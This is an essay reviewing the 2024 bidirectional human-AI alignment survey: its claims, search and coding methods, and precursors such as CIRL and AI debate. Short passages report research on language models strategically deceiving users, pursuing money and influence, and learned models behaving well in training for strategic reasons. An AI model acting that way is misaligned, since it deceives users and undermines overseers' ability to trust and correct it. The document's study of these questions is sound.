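# Bidirectional human-AI alignment: the 2024 review and the workshops that followed

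## Human-computer interaction and AI alignment as they stood in early 2024

Bidirectional human-AI alignment is the view that alignment is a continuing two-way process, in which AI is fitted to people's purposes and people learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. The name dates from June 2024, when *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 411 research papers and sorted them into those two directions. Its 24 authors worked at three American universities and at Google and Microsoft.

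Four follow-ups came within two years. Shen, Ma and colleagues organised a workshop on 28 April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, in Singapore (*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*). Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) held a short open discussion of the idea at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in Yokohama at some point between 26 April and 1 May (*Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*). Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) then made the argument in a position paper at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in December 2025 (*Position*). The latest follow-up is a workshop that Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) proposed for CHI 2026 in Barcelona (*Human-AI Interaction Alignment*), which CHI (2025) scheduled for 15 April 2026.

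According to the 2024 review, machine-learning researchers and philosophers often treat alignment as a static, one-way process in which AI has to match people's goals. It is debatable whether this is fair to earlier alignment research. In the CHI 2026 proposal, Shen and colleagues added that alignment workshops had multiplied at machine-learning conferences in 2024, but that the human-computer interaction community was "notably absent". The division between the two fields is real, and much of it comes from differences in what each counts as evidence.

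### What HCI researchers do

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is a broad field that studies and designs how people use computers. For CHI 2025, authors sent their papers to eighteen subcommittees, including Accessibility, Privacy, Health, and Games & Play. Three of the eighteen are named Understanding People and differ only by method. According to *Papers track, post-PC outcomes report* (Verma, 2025), the qualitative one received 324 papers, the quantitative one 318 and the mixed-methods one 256, together nearly a fifth of all submissions.

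Qualitative work mostly means interviews and observation. A researcher might interview twenty nurses about their scheduling software, transcribe the interviews and look for patterns. Quantitative work is typically a user study, in which the researcher randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a system and measures how fast or how accurately they do a task, or what they believe afterwards. HCI researchers also build prototypes, because people are bad at predicting how they will use something they have never tried. Sometimes a hidden person does the job of software that does not exist yet. Reviewers accept all of these as research. The main criterion in CHI's *Guide to Reviewing Papers* is whether a submission makes a strong contribution to HCI, with a reminder that there are many ways to make one.

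By 2023 some of this work was about AI. In their workshop proposal, Shen and colleagues cite a CHI 2023 paper by Valdemar Danry and others, who compared ways for an AI system to explain itself and found that people judged logic more accurately when the system framed its explanation as a question. The experimenters measured people's judgments and used the AI system as part of the experimental setup.

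### Two kinds of alignment research

AI alignment is work to make AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. In their 2024 review, Shen and colleagues trace this concern to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be very sure it is the purpose they want.

"What people intend" can mean several things. Suppose a man tells an assistant to stop showing him betting offers, then taps on every one that slips through. An assistant that follows his instructions hides the offers, one that follows the preferences revealed by his behaviour shows him more, and one that serves his interests keeps hiding them even after he asks for them back. Shen and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, set out six such targets and chose values, meaning that the system does what people morally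 ought to do, as individuals or society define it. The usual training methods of the time aimed at the more modest targets of instructions and preferences.

Machine-learning researchers who work on instructions and preferences want a model that does what the user asked and gives answers people like. They develop training methods and test them on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring) or by asking people which of two models answered better. The failures they study already occur in existing systems, such as when a model ignores half of a request or flatters the user.

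AI-risk research is the part of alignment research that deals with loss of control over very capable AI. Its researchers ask what happens if a system learns a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, and how anyone could supervise work that people cannot easily check unaided, a problem they call scalable oversight. Much of this research concerned systems that did not exist in early 2024, so it relied largely on theory and staged demonstrations. Shen and colleagues mention one demonstration in which language models in text-based social environments pursued money, resources and influence. In another, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues reported that language models under pressure can strategically deceive their users.

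The two overlap. Both groups worry about specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way nobody wanted. The review also blurs the line in places. It borrows the AI-risk distinction between outer alignment (specifying the right purpose) and inner alignment (getting the system to adopt that purpose robustly), but counts work on instructions and preferences as effort on the inner problem. Many AI-risk researchers would probably object, since a model can please its raters while the goal it has learned stays unknown. Existential risk comes last in the review's list of five challenges and gets three sentences. So a claim that HCI has changed "alignment research", or failed to, is ambiguous unless the speaker says which of the two is meant.

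### Preference training, and what an HCI researcher would ask about it

Preference training means training a model on people's ratings or rankings of its outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied to instruction-following in 2022. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from example answers, then follow four steps.

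1. The model writes two answers to the same question. Suppose a user wants to know whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is a cheerful yes. Answer B explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can interfere with some of the tablets, and advises the user to check with a pharmacist.
2. A rater reads both and picks one, here B. The developer collects thousands of such choices.
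3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible under the formula

   $$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,B)-r(x,A))}}$$

   If B scores one point more than A, the formula predicts that raters will pick B about 73% of the time. With equal scores it predicts an even split.
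4. Engineers adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores. They maximise

   $$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

   where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy from before this step, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

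The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the question and the answer. It has no term for the person who chose, the interface they used, or the date, all of which an HCI researcher would ask about.

Ratings can depend on who gives them. The rater in the example might be a healthy 25-year-old contractor. A retired patient taking three medications might choose differently, or choose B for other reasons. A single score fitted to everyone's choices averages their preferences, and where they disagree it mostly reflects the larger group. Shen and colleagues observe that many alignment papers refer to humans in general without specifying a group. Some machine-learning researchers had already addressed the issue. *Whose opinions do language models reflect?*, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2023. In HCI, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues had proposed "jury learning"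 at CHI 2022 as a way to bring dissenting voices into machine-learning models.

The rating interface also matters. Raters who must choose between two answers can't report that both are bad, or that one is correct but too long to read on a phone. If they are paid by the item, they lose money by spending time on a long, careful answer. An HCI researcher would test for interface effects by showing the same pairs of answers on two different rating screens and comparing the choices. If the choices differ, a reward model trained on them has partly learned the effects of the screen design.

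Using an AI system can also change the people who rate its answers. Someone who gets good answers about her medication for a year may stop calling her pharmacist, and if a company then asks her to compare two answers, she may rate them differently than she would have before. Ratings collected only once cannot capture that change. By early 2024 there was some evidence of such effects. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, whom Shen and colleagues cite in the CHI 2026 proposal, reported at CHI 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model affects the writer's own views.

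A machine-learning researcher could fairly reply that pairs of answers are easy to collect and compare, whereas a chatbot may well be replaced before a year-long study of it ends. HCI's questions are good, but its methods are slow relative to the release schedule of the systems under study, and in early 2024 nobody had a standard way to turn a set of interviews into a term in the formula.

### How much checking each kind of publication gets

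A systematic review surveys the literature by a fixed procedure. The reviewers decide where to search and which search terms to use, apply written rules for keeping or dropping each paper, and report how many papers survived each stage, so that another team could repeat the search and get roughly the same set of papers, called the corpus. They then code the corpus, which means labeling each paper by the topics it addresses so that they can count topics. Shen and colleagues based their review on PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines developed in medicine. A procedure like this makes it harder for reviewers to pick papers to suit a thesis. It doesn't prevent them from searching in the wrong places, so a topic can look neglected because nobody searched where its papers are. The review first appeared as a preprint, which authors can post before peer review.

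A full conference paper gets much more checking. Under CHI's *Papers Review Process* for 2025, every submission that passes an initial screening goes to two associate chairs and two outside reviewers, who are not told who wrote it. Authors whose papers clear a threshold have five weeks to revise, and the same people then read the new version. Verma reports that the committee conditionally accepted 1,249 of 5,014 completed submissions, or 24.9%. None of the five items in the bidirectional series is a full conference paper.

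Conferences judge a workshop proposal as a plan for a meeting. ICLR accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals for 2025, basing the number on the rooms available in Singapore. At CHI, a jury advises the chairs, who accepted between 25% and 47% of proposals in the years before 2025, according to CHI's *Workshops*. The organisers then choose among participants' papers using their own criteria. Under the 2026 edition of CHI's *Workshops*, only the organisers' proposal goes into the conference's published Extended Abstracts. A citation to a CHI workshop therefore usually leads to a plan written months before the workshop took place.

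A special interest group session (SIG) is a short open discussion at CHI, with no reviewed papers of its own. CHI's *Special Interest Groups* allows 75 minutes per session and calls for a proposal of up to five pages. A committee need not review the proposal, and the organisers should expect no formal feedback beyond acceptance or rejection. The first criterion is whether the topic will attract a large audience.

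A position paper argues for a view about how a field should work, and reviewers judge it as an argument. In its 2025 call, NeurIPS promised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and asked for clear reasoning with evidence where appropriate. It told reviewers they need not agree with the position. NeurIPS (2025) reported that in its first year the track accepted 40 of 496 papers, about 8%, aimed for at least three reviews per paper, and used an author survey instead of the usual written rebuttal. This rate is well below CHI's, but the two are hard to compare because NeurIPS excluded withdrawn and screened-out papers from the 496 and deliberately kept acceptances low to give each paper more attention. Reviewers mainly judged whether a position deserved a wider hearing, and they could decide that it did without having an opinion on whether the authors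 had labelled 411 papers correctly.

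## Did alignment research run only one way before 2024?

Shen and colleagues claim in the review's abstract, and again in its introduction, that researchers often view alignment as "a static, unidirectional process". Both times they cite the Wikipedia article on AI alignment, accessed on 5 May 2024 (item 212 in their reference list).

Wikipedia is a poor source for this charge. The word "often" makes it a claim about frequency, and an encyclopedia article can at most show how its editors summarised the field that spring. Shen and colleagues also say that their own reading of the literature revealed a neglect of interaction and long-term change. They cite two studies as illustrations, one in which people got no use out of AI explanations that developers considered effective, and another in which AI writing assistance changed how people wrote. Both are good evidence that interaction matters,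 but neither shows whether alignment researchers had overlooked it. The corpus is little help with older work, since it mostly starts in January 2019 and leaves out multi-agent research.

The wording changed in the follow-ups. For the CHI 2025 session, Shen and colleagues wrote that researchers had "primarily" approached alignment in a static and one-way manner, a stronger claim than the earlier "often". In the abstract of the NeurIPS position paper, Shen and colleagues lead with the safer complaint that researchers lack a clear shared understanding of what alignment is, and cite the same review of over 400 papers as evidence.

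The charge combines two complaints, either of which could be true without the other. Research is unidirectional if only the AI system adapts, and static if it treats what people want as fixed.

### A game in which the human teaches

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is an obvious counterexample to "unidirectional". Eight years before the review, it described alignment as a game that a human and a robot play together. The computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote the paper. When Shen and colleagues explain why they chose values as the goal of alignment, they quote a sentence Russell wrote in 2014, which also opens the 2016 paper's abstract.

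The starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward would make those actions the best choice. The method assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that people don't teach this way. A robot that watches someone make coffee efficiently won't learn where the spare coffee is, or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would slow down and show it these things, and the robot might ask about the buttons.

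Their game allows for this. It runs as follows.

1. The game starts in some state of the world $s$, with a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is.
2. On each turn both players see the current state and choose their actions, $a^H$ for the human and $a^R$ for the robot. Each sees what the other did.
3. Both earn the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot has no separate interest to pursue, so its only handicap is that it doesn't know $\theta$.
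4. The robot uses the human's action to revise its estimate of $\theta$. The world moves to a new state and the next turn begins.

No rule tells the human to teach or the robot to learn. They do both because it raises the score they share.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. The robot expects her to do whatever earns the most on her own turn. If she makes two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and acts on the average, 0.25. If she makes one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

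| Human makes | Her turn earns | Robot's estimate of $\theta$ | Robot makes | Its turn earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the better move if she ignores the robot, but it misleads the robot into thinking that she strongly prefers staples. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.10 on the robot's. Two staples followed by the robot's ninety are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while the mixed option is worth 51 in total, so she should choose the mixed option once $\theta$ rises above 41/92. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92. She should therefore make one of each when $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, rather than only at exactly 0.5, as she would if she ignored the robot's learning.

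Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with ones designed to teach, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot did better after the demonstrations designed to teach. It learned best when it expected the human to be fairly competent but not perfect. The "human" in these trials was an algorithm, so an HCI researcher would not count this as a user study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did predict, however, that people with experience of such systems will switch from expert demonstrations to instructive ones.

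Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games, which let them handle larger problems and relax the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the solutions, the human still teaches, and the robot earns more reward because it recognises her actions as teaching. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the two players may have to do entirely different jobs, so the robot can't succeed by copying the human.

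This work is hard to call unidirectional, because the human changes what she does in response to how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that their solutions might help to train people as better teachers, which is close to what the review calls aligning humans to AI. The label "static" fits better, since the formal definition of the game describes $\theta$ as a set of "static reward parameters". A human whose $\theta$ starts at 0.49 will finish at 0.49, no matter how many paperclips the robot makes or how long she works with it. Research on values that change under AI influence has to drop that assumption.

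### Experiments on the people who judge

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modelled the human mathematically, whereas Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, wanted to run experiments on real people. They argued that if people could reliably answer every question about their values, the only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and run out of time, and how a researcher phrases a question can make their answers better or worse. Irving and Askell suspected that "Do you prefer A or B?" was often a worse question than one that first gave the rater an argument to consider. An HCI researcher would have much the same worry about a rating screen.

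They concentrated on debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and developers train the systems to win. Debate could help a good judge reach correct answers that she would never have found alone, but if the judge were prejudiced, training would reward the systems for exploiting the prejudice. Whether debate works therefore depends partly on how good people are at judging, which nobody knew at the time.

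AI systems in 2019 could not debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play both debaters and the judge. They compared this to the HCI technique of having a hidden person play the software, except that the judge would know the debaters were human. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result because a judge could expose human liars by making them invent details quickly.

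In another informal trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater had no way of noticing the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, which fixed the interaction between judge and debater without any machine learning.

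They also asked whether people could learn to judge better. They modelled the idea on forecasting research, in which brief training in probability still improved people's predictions a year or two later. In the review's terms, this is aligning humans to AI, since the purpose is to help people evaluate and criticise what AI systems tell them. The proposal came from people at OpenAI concerned with advanced AI, five years before the review.

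The paper also contains evidence for the other side. Irving and Askell wrote that most AI safety researchers were focused on machine learning, and that this was not enough background to run the experiments. They announced on OpenAI's website that the company was looking for full-time social scientists to do the work, which suggests that the field had too few of them. And although they wanted to study people closely, they defined the right answer as the one a person would give with unlimited knowledge and time to think. They did not plan to study how years of using AI might change that person's values.

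### Two frameworks from late 2023

Shen and colleagues drew directly on two papers that appeared a few months before their review. The first, *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), examines how an interface can help a user align an AI system during use. It was written by five HCI and machine-learning researchers, mostly at Google. Two of them, Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris, later co-wrote the review, which quotes the paper's definition of alignment.

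Terry and colleagues divide an interaction into the user's input (such as "Write a TODO app"), the system's processing and its output, and name an alignment problem for each.

- Specification alignment means that the user can tell the system what she wants and check that it understood. The system might reply that it will write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML, with buttons to add and delete items, and she can correct it before it starts.
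- Process alignment means that she can influence how the system does the work. It could show her a plain-language outline of the program and let her edit it, so that her edits change the code. Terry and colleagues call such an outline a surrogate process, because it is a simplified stand-in for what the system really does.
- Evaluation support, which they later renamed evaluation alignment, means that she can check and understand the result. The system might run the code in a safe environment and add comments explaining it.

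Both sides adjust here, since the user learns how the system has interpreted her request and revises it in response. But Terry and colleagues consider only one user, one AI system and what they call moment-to-moment interaction. They set aside specification gaming and deceptive AI, the subjects AI-risk researchers would raise first. They also say little about how a year of having software written for her affects the user's own judgment, the kind of change Shen and colleagues accuse others of neglecting.

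In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing AI systems at three levels. For misinformation, a capability test would measure how often a system produces false statements. A human-interaction test would check whether people believe them, which may depend on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as AI-generated. A systemic-impact test would look for effects on public knowledge or trust in the media.

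Shen and colleagues support their call for a two-way view with a sentence from a paper by Weidinger and colleagues: "The interaction of technical and social components determines whether risk manifests." That paper credits the point to a 2012 work by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. Safety engineers had already begun to move from assessing parts separately to studying whole systems, including the people in them.

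A survey in the same paper is more useful for the charge. Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and sorted them by level. Most tested capability, and evaluations of human interaction or systemic impact were rare. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, and it covers tests of finished systems, so it can't show what alignment researchers believed. But because it is an actual count, it supports the complaint about interaction far better than the Wikipedia article does. The review's reference list already included both.

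### How much of the charge survives

Shen and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had focused on the methods developers used most. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the dominant techniques all treat alignment as something done to the model, during or after training. The paper names three: reinforcement learning from human feedback; Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to judge answers against written principles; and direct preference optimisation, which fits a model to people's choices without a separate reward model. This approach makes it seem natural to test the model alone. A chatbot tested that way can get an excellent score for truthfulness even if its users cannot check what it tells them, which Terry and colleagues would count as a failure of alignment.

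Preference training before 2024 was also static in that developers typically trained against a target fixed by ratings they had already collected. They could collect more, and Irving and Askell had pointed out in 2019 that the questions for raters must change as a system learns to do new things. But the purpose of such new ratings is to keep up with changes in the model, and a developer can gather them every week without asking whether the raters or the product's users want something different from what they wanted a year ago.

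"Unidirectional" describes industry practice better than it describes alignment theory. Researchers had been modelling humans who teach since 2016, and in 2019 Irving and Askell, at a leading AI company, proposed training human judges. "Static" fairly describes most of the theory as well as the practice. Assistance games, such as the one with the paperclips, usually hold the human's reward constant, and the idealised answers that Irving and Askell had in mind don't change with experience either. Shen and colleagues could have supported the term "static" by citing the definition of the 2016 game.

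## How the 2024 review chose its 411 papers, and what it left out

The review's evidence about alignment research comes from its 411 papers, apart from Wikipedia and a few illustrative studies. Shen and colleagues count how many of these papers deal with each topic and call the rarer topics underexplored. These counts depend heavily on where they searched. They describe the search in an appendix, in enough detail for a reader to see what they left out and that parts of the description can't be right.

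### From 34,213 records to 411

The search covered HCI, machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Shen and colleagues followed the PRISMA guidelines and worked in three stages.

1. Identification. They collected papers published mainly between January 2019 and January 2024, a period they associate with the arrival of general-purpose generative AI. For HCI they used CHI and three smaller conferences: CSCW (collaborative work), UIST (interface technology) and IUI (intelligent interfaces). For NLP they used ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, together with Findings, a series for papers that such conferences accept outside the main programme. For machine learning they used ICLR and NeurIPS.
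2. Screening. They kept a paper if its title or abstract contained at least one word from a list of keywords.
3. Eligibility. They read the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers and kept those that could help to answer one of six questions, unless a paper met one of their criteria for exclusion.

| Stage | Papers left | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 34,213 | |
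| Screening | 2,136 | 6.2% |
| Eligibility | 411 | 19.2% |

About 1.2% of the records passed both screening stages. Most exclusions came at the keyword stage, which removed 32,077 papers. The eligibility stage removed another 1,725.

The rule as described can't have produced the first cut. The keyword list has twelve groups of words, including "model", "algorithm", "user", "evaluate" and "understand". Nearly all machine-learning abstracts contain "model" or "algorithm", and few HCI abstracts lack both "user" and "interaction". The rule should therefore have removed almost no papers, but the first cut removed 94% of the 34,213. Even if only half of them had contained a keyword, about 17,000 would have remained, eight times as many as did.

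A paper probably needed matches from several groups at once, for example a word for people, a word for AI and a word for a topic such as trust. But Shen and colleagues don't state this rule, and another team could get a very different number of papers depending on which groups it required. They also attribute the original 34,213 records to a keyword search in the caption of their flow diagram, whereas in the text they apply the keywords afterwards.

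Elsewhere in the appendix, Shen and colleagues report that they retrieved 34,190 papers from three databases, 23 fewer than the 34,213 they started with. The team may have added the other 23 by hand, but a longer version of the preprint, with 485 references, lists 38 hand-picked additions. That version lists the corpus by reference number, and the list comes to 404 different papers (148 from HCI, 218 from NLP and machine learning, and the 38 hand-picked ones), seven short of 411. These differences are too small to change any finding, but they mean that nobody can rebuild the corpus exactly.

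### The six eligibility questions

The questions that decided the second cut were, in slightly simplified form:

1. Which human values have researchers aligned AI models with?
2. How did they measure or model human values to guide AI development?
3. How did they build those values into AI?
4. How did studies improve people's understanding and evaluation of AI alignment?
5. Which practices in designing interfaces and interactions help people and AI to collaborate?
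6. How have developers adapted AI to groups with different values?

Four of the six questions are about fitting AI to people. The other two, on understanding and interface design, are about the human side, but none of the six asks directly what AI does to the people who use it. This is an odd omission, since the review criticizes other researchers for neglecting long-term change in people. The study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on opinionated writing assistants appeared at CHI in 2023, so it met the venue and date criteria, but a reviewer would have had to read one of the questions generously to include it.

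The reviewers probably read the six questions generously, since a paper only had to "potentially" answer one of them. The review ended up with sections on creativity, education and jobs, which none of the questions mentions. More than a dozen people filtered the papers, so they could have applied these loose criteria less consistently than one careful person would have. Shen and colleagues give no measure of how often two of them would have agreed on whether to include a paper.

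### Two coders per paper and an agreement of 0.78

Shen and colleagues coded the papers in two rounds and report the agreement between coders. In the first round, they gave a short label to each sentence that answered one of the six questions. Hua Shen, the first author, labelled all the papers after reading their abstracts and introductions. Twelve colleagues divided the same papers among themselves, with one team taking HCI and another taking NLP and machine learning. Shen drafted the framework from these labels and the group revised it.

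The counts come from the second round of coding, in which two authors independently marked whether each paper dealt with each topic in the finished framework. A footnote reports a "joint probability of agreement" of 0.78, meaning the two gave the same answer 78% of the time.

That sounds high, but coders can agree often without agreeing about anything interesting. If a topic is rare, both will answer "no" for nearly every paper, and they will match on nearly every paper even if they never pick out the same one. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance:

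$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. If each coder applies a label to a share $q$ of the papers, independently of the other, both will say yes to $q^2$ of them and both will say no to $(1-q)^2$. Chance agreement is the sum of the two:

$$p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

In the next table, the observed agreement stays at 0.78 and the share varies. The shares are illustrative because Shen and colleagues don't report each coder's separate rates or a kappa for each topic.

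| Share of papers each coder labels | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| One quarter | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| One fifth | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| One eighth | 0.78 | about 0 |

As an example of the bottom row, suppose two coders each apply the label to 50 of 400 papers. An agreement of 0.78 means that they disagree on 88 papers, so only six papers get the label from both coders. That is about as many as if each coder had chosen 50 papers at random.

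If two coders each label a tenth of the papers, the formula gives a kappa of −0.22, but they could not actually get that result. They can disagree on at most a fifth of the papers, so they must agree on at least 80%. At 80% agreement, no paper would be labelled by both coders, and kappa would be −0.11.

The 0.78 is presumably an average over all the topics, so agreement was probably higher than that on the rare topics and lower on some common ones. A few disagreements can sharply lower kappa for a rare label, so a low value would not prove that the coders were careless. But the topics that the review calls underexplored are the rare ones. A reader who wants to know whether only a few papers really dealt with a topic needs the agreement on that topic rather than the average.

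### Research in other venues

The venue list leaves out much of the alignment literature. It omits ICML, which ranks with ICLR and NeurIPS among the leading machine-learning conferences. It also omits AAAI, a large general AI conference, and all the robotics conferences. Shen and colleagues excluded workshops and didn't search the Alignment Forum or similar websites, where AI-risk researchers post much of their work.

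The review used arXiv preprints and papers from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI, only as supplements. After drafting its framework, the team read the FAccT and AIES papers to find topics it had missed, and added regulation and policy as a result. It also added papers that it came across in related work and judged highly relevant. One was "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, one of the best-known papers on the subject, which the search as designed would have missed because it appeared at ICML. Another was Terry and colleagues' framework for interactive AI. Such additions improve a review, but they favour work that the reviewers already know or, as with Terry's paper, helped to write.

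The corpus probably underrepresents AI-risk research most. In their background section, Shen and colleagues have separate paragraphs on specification gaming, scalable oversight and existential risk, which together cite seventeen sources. Only one of these is in the corpus, a paper by Terry and colleagues that sets aside specification gaming and deceptive AI. The corpus omits the demonstration of language models pursuing money and influence in text-based environments, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that the review cites on scalable oversight.

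Some of the seventeen would be missing from the corpus anyway, because background sections normally cite outside work and several of the seventeen are too old or too recent for the search. The corpus may also hold other papers on the same subjects. But it is a poor basis for any claim about what AI-risk researchers think or neglect, because the reviewers did not search the places where many of them publish.

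### Research the criteria excluded

The written criteria narrowed the selection further. Shen and colleagues concentrated on language models that work with text, so they excluded speech, audio, video and computer vision. They also excluded interaction for accessibility and interaction through games, phones, wearable devices, self-driving cars and physical robots. They left out work on art, design, emotion and multi-agent reinforcement learning, along with NLP papers about particular tasks such as translation, hate speech and adversarial attacks. They treated English as the main language.

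Several of these exclusions are right. Papers that use "alignment" in other computing senses, such as matching the same sentence in two languages, don't belong in the review. Limiting the review to text is also a defensible way for a team of 24 to keep the work manageable. Other exclusions fit poorly with the review's own aims.

Accessibility is the clearest omission. Disabled people are among the users most likely to be poorly served by a system designed for an average person. The review recommends that researchers specify which people they mean rather than write about humans in general, so it had good reason to include them.

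The preference for English creates a similar difficulty. Shen and colleagues chose the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values partly because it applies to most people across countries and cultures. They matched the values in the theory to the papers in their corpus and found no paper on, among others, obedience, respect for tradition or honouring elders. Few AI researchers anywhere may study these values, but the search could also have missed such work because it favoured English and excluded work on languages with little training data.

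Leaving out internal representations (the patterns of activity inside a neural network) matters mainly for AI-risk research, where many researchers want to examine these patterns to find out what goal a model has learned. Shen and colleagues appear to agree with them. They recommend that future research compare an AI system's behavior with the activity of its neurons, which they liken to a polygraph test, although their review excluded the papers that had already taken this direction.

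The team didn't apply its criteria consistently. The corpus includes a 2020 study by Zahra Ashktorab and others of how people and AI collaborate in a cooperative game. The review cites GenAssist, a 2023 system that makes image generation accessible, as an example of work on creative uses of AI, although the criteria exclude both accessibility and images. Shen and colleagues don't report how many papers each criterion removed, so readers can't tell how often they made exceptions.

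### Research before 2019 and after January 2024

The cut-off for papers was five months before publication, which is quick for a review of this size. The review also includes a few later papers, such as a February 2024 preprint on the cultural alignment of language models. The cut-off became more of a problem as others relied on the count. When Shen and colleagues cited the review in their December 2025 NeurIPS position paper, even its newest papers were nearly two years old.

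Because of its starting date, the main search period excludes two counterexamples to the charge that research has been one-way: the 2016 game of paperclips and staples, and the faster solution method from 2018.

### Four works run through the filter

Taking some actual papers through the stages shows how the rules combine. The results are not always what the rules would predict.

The first, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019), studied how AI agents cooperate with people in a simple environment based on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. Developers often train such agents by self-play, where an agent practises with copies of itself. Agents trained this way did very well with each other, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that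 model. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents designed with people in mind did better because they adapted to their partner.

The paper by Carroll and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS in the right year, and its title contains several keywords. The eligibility criteria should have excluded it, because they rule out both game interaction and self-play. The stated reason for excluding self-play is that it produces agents that "overfit to their training partners" and don't generalise well to humans. Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated this problem and were trying to solve it, so the criterion uses a finding of this research as a reason to exclude it. The paper is nevertheless in the corpus, and the longer version of the preprint lists it with the NLP and machine-learning papers. Someone on the team evidently saw that it was relevant and kept it.

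Its inclusion also gives a clue about how the keyword search worked. The abstract doesn't contain "align", "alignment", "value" or "trust", so if the team did require matches from several groups of words, none of these can have been compulsory.

The review's search would not have found *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, because it appeared at ICML in 2022. The exclusions for games and for studies without human participants would have removed it anyway. The paper is one of the standard demonstrations of the inner alignment problem. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where the coin it had to reach was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

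Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, posted in June 2019. They argued that training might produce a model that pursues an objective of its own, and that such a model could behave well during training for strategic reasons. The paper was a theoretical preprint about what goes on inside a model, with no human participants. It could only have entered the review as a hand-picked supplement, and even then a strict reviewer would have excluded it for its subject.

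Work on value sensitive design has a better chance of inclusion. In this HCI approach, which long predates today's language models, designers work out who a system will affect, find out what those people care about and design for it. Haiyi Zhu and colleagues applied the approach to algorithms in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, published at CSCW in November 2018. The subject is close to ideal for this review and CSCW is on its list of venues, but the paper came out two months too early. A similar paper at CHI in 2021 would have qualified easily.

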